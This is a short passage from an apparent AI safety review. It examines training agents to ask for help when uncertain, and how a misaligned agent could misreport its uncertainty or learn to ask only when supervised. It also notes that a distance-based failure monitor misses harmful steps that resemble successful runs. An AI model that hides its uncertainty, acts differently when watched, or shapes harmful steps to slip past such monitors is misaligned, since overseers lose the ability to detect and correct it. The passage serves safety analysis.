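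A more serious objection is that an uncooperative agent could misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably do this. He wants training to leave the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask, and says his approach is not a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. But this training could generalise badly. If people supervise every training episode, "ask when uncertain" and "ask when uncertain and supervised" earn the same rewards, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun.

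An external monitor can flag a problem even if the agent does not ask for help. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* uses only successful runs as its reference, so it needs no labelled failures, and it scores a new run by its most unusual step. Like other distance-based detectors, it would give a low score to a harmful step that resembles the steps of successful runs.
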